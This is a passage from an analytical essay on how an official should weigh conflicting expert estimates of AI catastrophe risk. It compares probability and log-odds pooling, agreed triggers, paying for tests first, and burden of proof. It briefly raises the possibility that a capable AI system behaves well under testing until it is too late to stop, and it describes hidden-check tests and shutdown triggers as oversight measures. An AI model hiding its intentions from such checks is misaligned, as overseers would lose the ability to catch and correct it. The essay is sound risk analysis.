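B and C disagree by a factor of eight but recommend the same thing, so the official doesn't need to choose between them. The official only has to decide how much more to trust A than the other two.

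The thresholds also depend on the values assigned to the outcomes. If a disaster meant a loss of 10,000, they would fall to 0.05% and 0.3%, and even A's estimate would support only a conditional release. If the loss stayed at 1,000 but the system would help cure a major disease, making a release worth 100 and a conditional release 60, the thresholds would rise to 5% and 30%. A conditional release would then be acceptable even if the risk were several times B's estimate.

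### Two ways to average

The obvious way to combine the estimates is to average the probabilities, which statisticians call linear pooling. The main alternative, logarithmic pooling, averages the log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that. If the official gives C a weight *w* and A the remaining 1 − *w*, the two rules are:

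- Linear: *p* = *w* × 0.4 + (1 − *w*) × 0.001
- Logarithmic: ln[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] = *w* × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.6) + (1 − *w*) × ln(0.001 ÷ 0.999)

Logarithmic pooling gives very low estimates much more influence than ordinary averaging does. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of 0.1% and 50%, which logarithmic pooling combines into about 3%. Their ordinary average is about 25%.

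| Pooling rule | Weight on C at which conditional release beats release | Weight on C at which refusal wins |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging probabilities | 1.0% | 7.3% |
| Averaging log-odds | 25% | 53% |

If C has 20% of the weight, averaging probabilities gives a risk of 8.1% and the official should refuse. Averaging log-odds gives 0.37%, and the official should approve the release without conditions.

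The choice of averaging rule can therefore matter more than the weights. When the official scored B and C on seed questions, correcting for related seeds raised C's share of their combined weight from 0.5% to about 12%. The same change between A and C would turn a release into a refusal if the official averaged probabilities, but would not change the decision if they averaged log-odds. Including B also matters. With equal weights on all three advisers, averaging probabilities gives 15% and averaging log-odds gives 3.2%, so both rules favour refusal, though log-odds averaging does so only narrowly.

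*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that logarithmic pooling typically does better than linear pooling on real forecasts, perhaps because it gives more weight to experts when they call something unlikely. Jonathan Baron and colleagues give another reason in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. An estimate of a probability near zero can be much too high but only slightly too low, so random errors pull the average towards 50%. Suppose 20 advisers all believe the risk is 0.1%, but one misreads the question and answers 10%. The average rises to 0.6%, enough to change the official's decision from release to conditional release, whereas the log-odds figure rises only to 0.13%. But the forecasts that researchers can score are mostly about ordinary events, and the rule that works best on those may not work best for an AI catastrophe.

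### Which rule fits the disagreement

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, worked out when each rule gives exactly the right answer. Averaging probabilities is correct when one of several alternatives holds and nobody knows which. This may be the case with A and C. If A is right that good behaviour in tests carries over to real use, the risk is tiny, and if C is right that it doesn't, the risk is large. The weight on C is then the probability that C is right.

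If the advisers instead have independent evidence about the same question, the official should combine the evidence rather than average the conclusions. Suppose two advisers both started at 0.5%, ran separate experiments, and both arrived at 2%. Either estimate alone would support a conditional release. But each experiment multiplied the odds of disaster by about four, so together they multiplied them by about 16, which raises the risk to 7.7%. The official should refuse the release, even though both kinds of averaging would give 2%.

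Tammet and colleagues also simulated the losses from using the wrong rule. Several common rules always led to the same choice when the decision depended on whether the risk was above or below 50%, but they sometimes led to different choices at thresholds of 20% and 80%. The official's thresholds of 0.5% and 3% are far from 50%, so a rule that has done well on yes-or-no accuracy could still be a bad choice here.

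Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, conclude that no rule suits every occasion. They describe a problem with linear pooling that applies directly to the official. Suppose the official would adopt A's figure after hearing only A, and C's figure after hearing only C. If the official thought beforehand that A and C might disagree, no consistent set of beliefs would lead the official to adopt the average of their figures after hearing both. Logarithmic pooling, which averages log-odds, can waste evidence. If one person sees 20 heads in 100 tosses of a coin and another sees 80 in 200, together they have seen 100 heads in 300, but equal-weight logarithmic pooling treats this as 50 in 150.

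### Does averaging hand the decision to C?

Simple averaging gives alarmed advisers so much influence that C alone would outweigh twelve advisers who agreed with A. The average of the thirteen estimates would be 3.2%, and the official would still refuse. Anyone who wanted to block a release could do so by finding one credible expert with a high enough estimate.

A comment under the LessWrong essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* shows how averaging probabilities can give an absurd result. In its example, nine people say a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and one person says 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain.

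The essay defends averaging by pointing to the stakes. If there is a 10% chance that C is right, a release has a 90% chance of being worth 9 and a 10% chance of being worth −390. Its expected value is 8.1 − 39 = −30.9, so the official should refuse even though A is probably right. C's view outweighs A's because the possible loss is so large, just as a small chance of fire is a good reason to buy insurance.

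This reply is convincing as long as the 10% is a considered judgment. The lottery example goes wrong because everyone knows how lotteries work, so the tenth person deserves almost no weight. Another commenter imagines a case where the outlier deserves most of the weight. Nine people estimate from general principles that you have almost no chance of catching a virus with a certain genetic sequence, while the tenth has looked it up and found that every known variant of the Covid-19 virus contains it. An official can't distinguish these cases using the numbers alone and has to ask how C arrived at 40%.

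Averaging log-odds doesn't remove the problem, because it gives similar power to the most confident optimist. With equal weights on A and C, the combined risk is 2.5%, which supports a conditional release. If A said 0.001% instead of 0.1%, two estimates which a track record can't distinguish, the combined risk would fall to 0.26%, and the official would release the system without conditions.

Averaging probabilities therefore seems safer when advisers disagree about basic assumptions, provided the weights reflect the advisers' reasons. With this rule and these payoffs, the official would need about 93% confidence in A over C to approve even a conditional release, and 99% to approve an unrestricted one. The tests and records described earlier are unlikely to justify that much confidence in A, so the official may do better to look for an option that doesn't require it.

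### Measures that all the advisers can accept

A policy can be worthwhile whichever adviser is right. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the existential risk were negligible. Better protection for hospital computers, for instance, would help against ordinary criminals as well as a rogue AI system.

Opponents can agree on many such measures. In November 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with people who expect AI to transform the world within a decade. Both sides supported transparency from developers, independent audits and more government capacity to track AI, and both opposed letting AI control critical systems on its own. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) took a similar approach for Europe, choosing twenty policy options that performed well in all five of its AI scenarios, which include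 both an arms race between the United States and China and international cooperation.

The drawback is that measures everyone accepts may be too weak. A expects an unrestricted release to lose only 1 (0.1% of 1,000), so A would not give up more than 1 to make it safer unless the measure had other benefits. The conditional release gives up 4, and C would reject it unless its conditions removed at least 98.5% of the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want an international halt to the development of superintelligence, and audits alone would not satisfy them.

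Some compromises are possible, though. If better monitoring removed 90% of the risk instead of 80%, and the conditional release were still worth 6, B would support it. Making the conditions less burdensome could persuade A. An official could ask the company's engineers to work on both, which would be more productive than asking A and B to argue again about the risk.

### Commitments triggered by agreed evidence

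Advisers who disagree about what will happen can still agree on how to respond to a particular outcome. If the proposed test that hides checks among copies of real work found a serious unauthorised action, even A's estimate would rise to 3%, where refusal is as good as a conditional release. All three could therefore promise in advance to support refusal if the test finds such an action. A gives up little by promising this, because A doesn't expect the test to find one.

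They could not make the same kind of promise about a good result. A would then favour release, B conditional release and C refusal, so the official would still have to choose.

AI companies have made commitments of this kind. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. Its policy required the safeguards even though the company had not established that the model was dangerous. Critics object that companies write, interpret and can rewrite their own triggers. About a week before introducing the safeguards, Anthropic had narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. A government could reduce this problem by setting the trigger itself and having someone else judge whether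 it has been met.

A trigger is also useless if no warning comes before the disaster. Suppose the conditional release shuts the system down at the first serious incident, and such an incident would precede four in five disasters. The shutdown then removes four-fifths of the risk, as in the example. If an incident would precede only half of disasters, the expected value falls to 6 − 500*p*, and the official should refuse at any risk above 1.2% instead of 3%. C can reasonably object that a very capable system might behave well until it was too late to stop it.

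### Paying for information first

The official could delay the decision and run the test first. The test is worth running only if some result would change what the official does, and whether any result would depends on the official's current view of the advisers.

| | Weights of one-third each | Weights of 60% on A, 35% on B, 5% on C |
|---|---|---|
| Risk before the test | 15% | 3.8% |
| Choice before the test | Refusal | Refusal |
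| Risk after a good result | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Choice after a good result | Refusal | Conditional release |
| Most the test is worth | 0 | 3.1 |

These figures come from averaging the advisers' probabilities, with weights updated according to how well each adviser predicted the test result. With equal weights, the official would refuse whatever the test showed, so the test would be worth nothing. An official who trusted A most would put the chance of a good result at 85%, and a good result would lead to a conditional release worth 3.6. The test would then be worth up to 3.1, nearly a third of the value of an unrestricted release. Any benefits lost during the delay count against that 3.1.

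Information about AI also goes out of date quickly. Planned Obsolescence describes a 2025 trial by the evaluator METR in which access to AI tools from early that year seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. METR's attempt to study the tools of late 2025 didn't work as designed, because some programmers dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on rather than risk having to do their normal work without AI.

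Both sides have reasons to object to waiting. A company loses sales every month the tests last, and its competitors may not have to wait. Those who fear a catastrophe remember that tobacco companies delayed regulation for decades by calling for more research. The official can limit both problems by setting a deadline for the test and announcing beforehand what will happen if the result is unclear.

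### Who has to prove what

If the evidence stays unclear, the default option takes effect. An official can make refusal the default and require the developer to show that a system is safe, as drug regulators do with new medicines. In October 2025, Hinton, Bengio and many others signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

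Narayanan and Kapoor want those who favor restrictions to bear the burden of justifying them, because they think a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their argument is strongest when a restriction falls on people who pose little danger, such as researchers using a small open model, and weaker when a release could harm millions of people who had no say in it.

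Legislators have looked for a compromise. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft US bill, GAAIA, under which independent organisations would check developers' safety practices. The draft gave these organisations no power to enforce their recommendations, but a congressional aide said the version to be introduced would require companies to do whatever the organisations considered necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. In exchange, the bill would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Its sponsors presented this as a narrow measure about the safety of the most advanced systems, but many people disagreed.

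If A is right, the public loses a benefit worth 9 each time an official who refuses by default turns down a system like this one. Refusing by default also doesn't remove the need to judge experts, since somebody has to decide whether the developer has proved its case. A, B and C would each set a different standard of proof, and no developer could yet meet C's. An official who places the burden on developers should therefore announce, before any company applies, what evidence would be enough and who will judge it.
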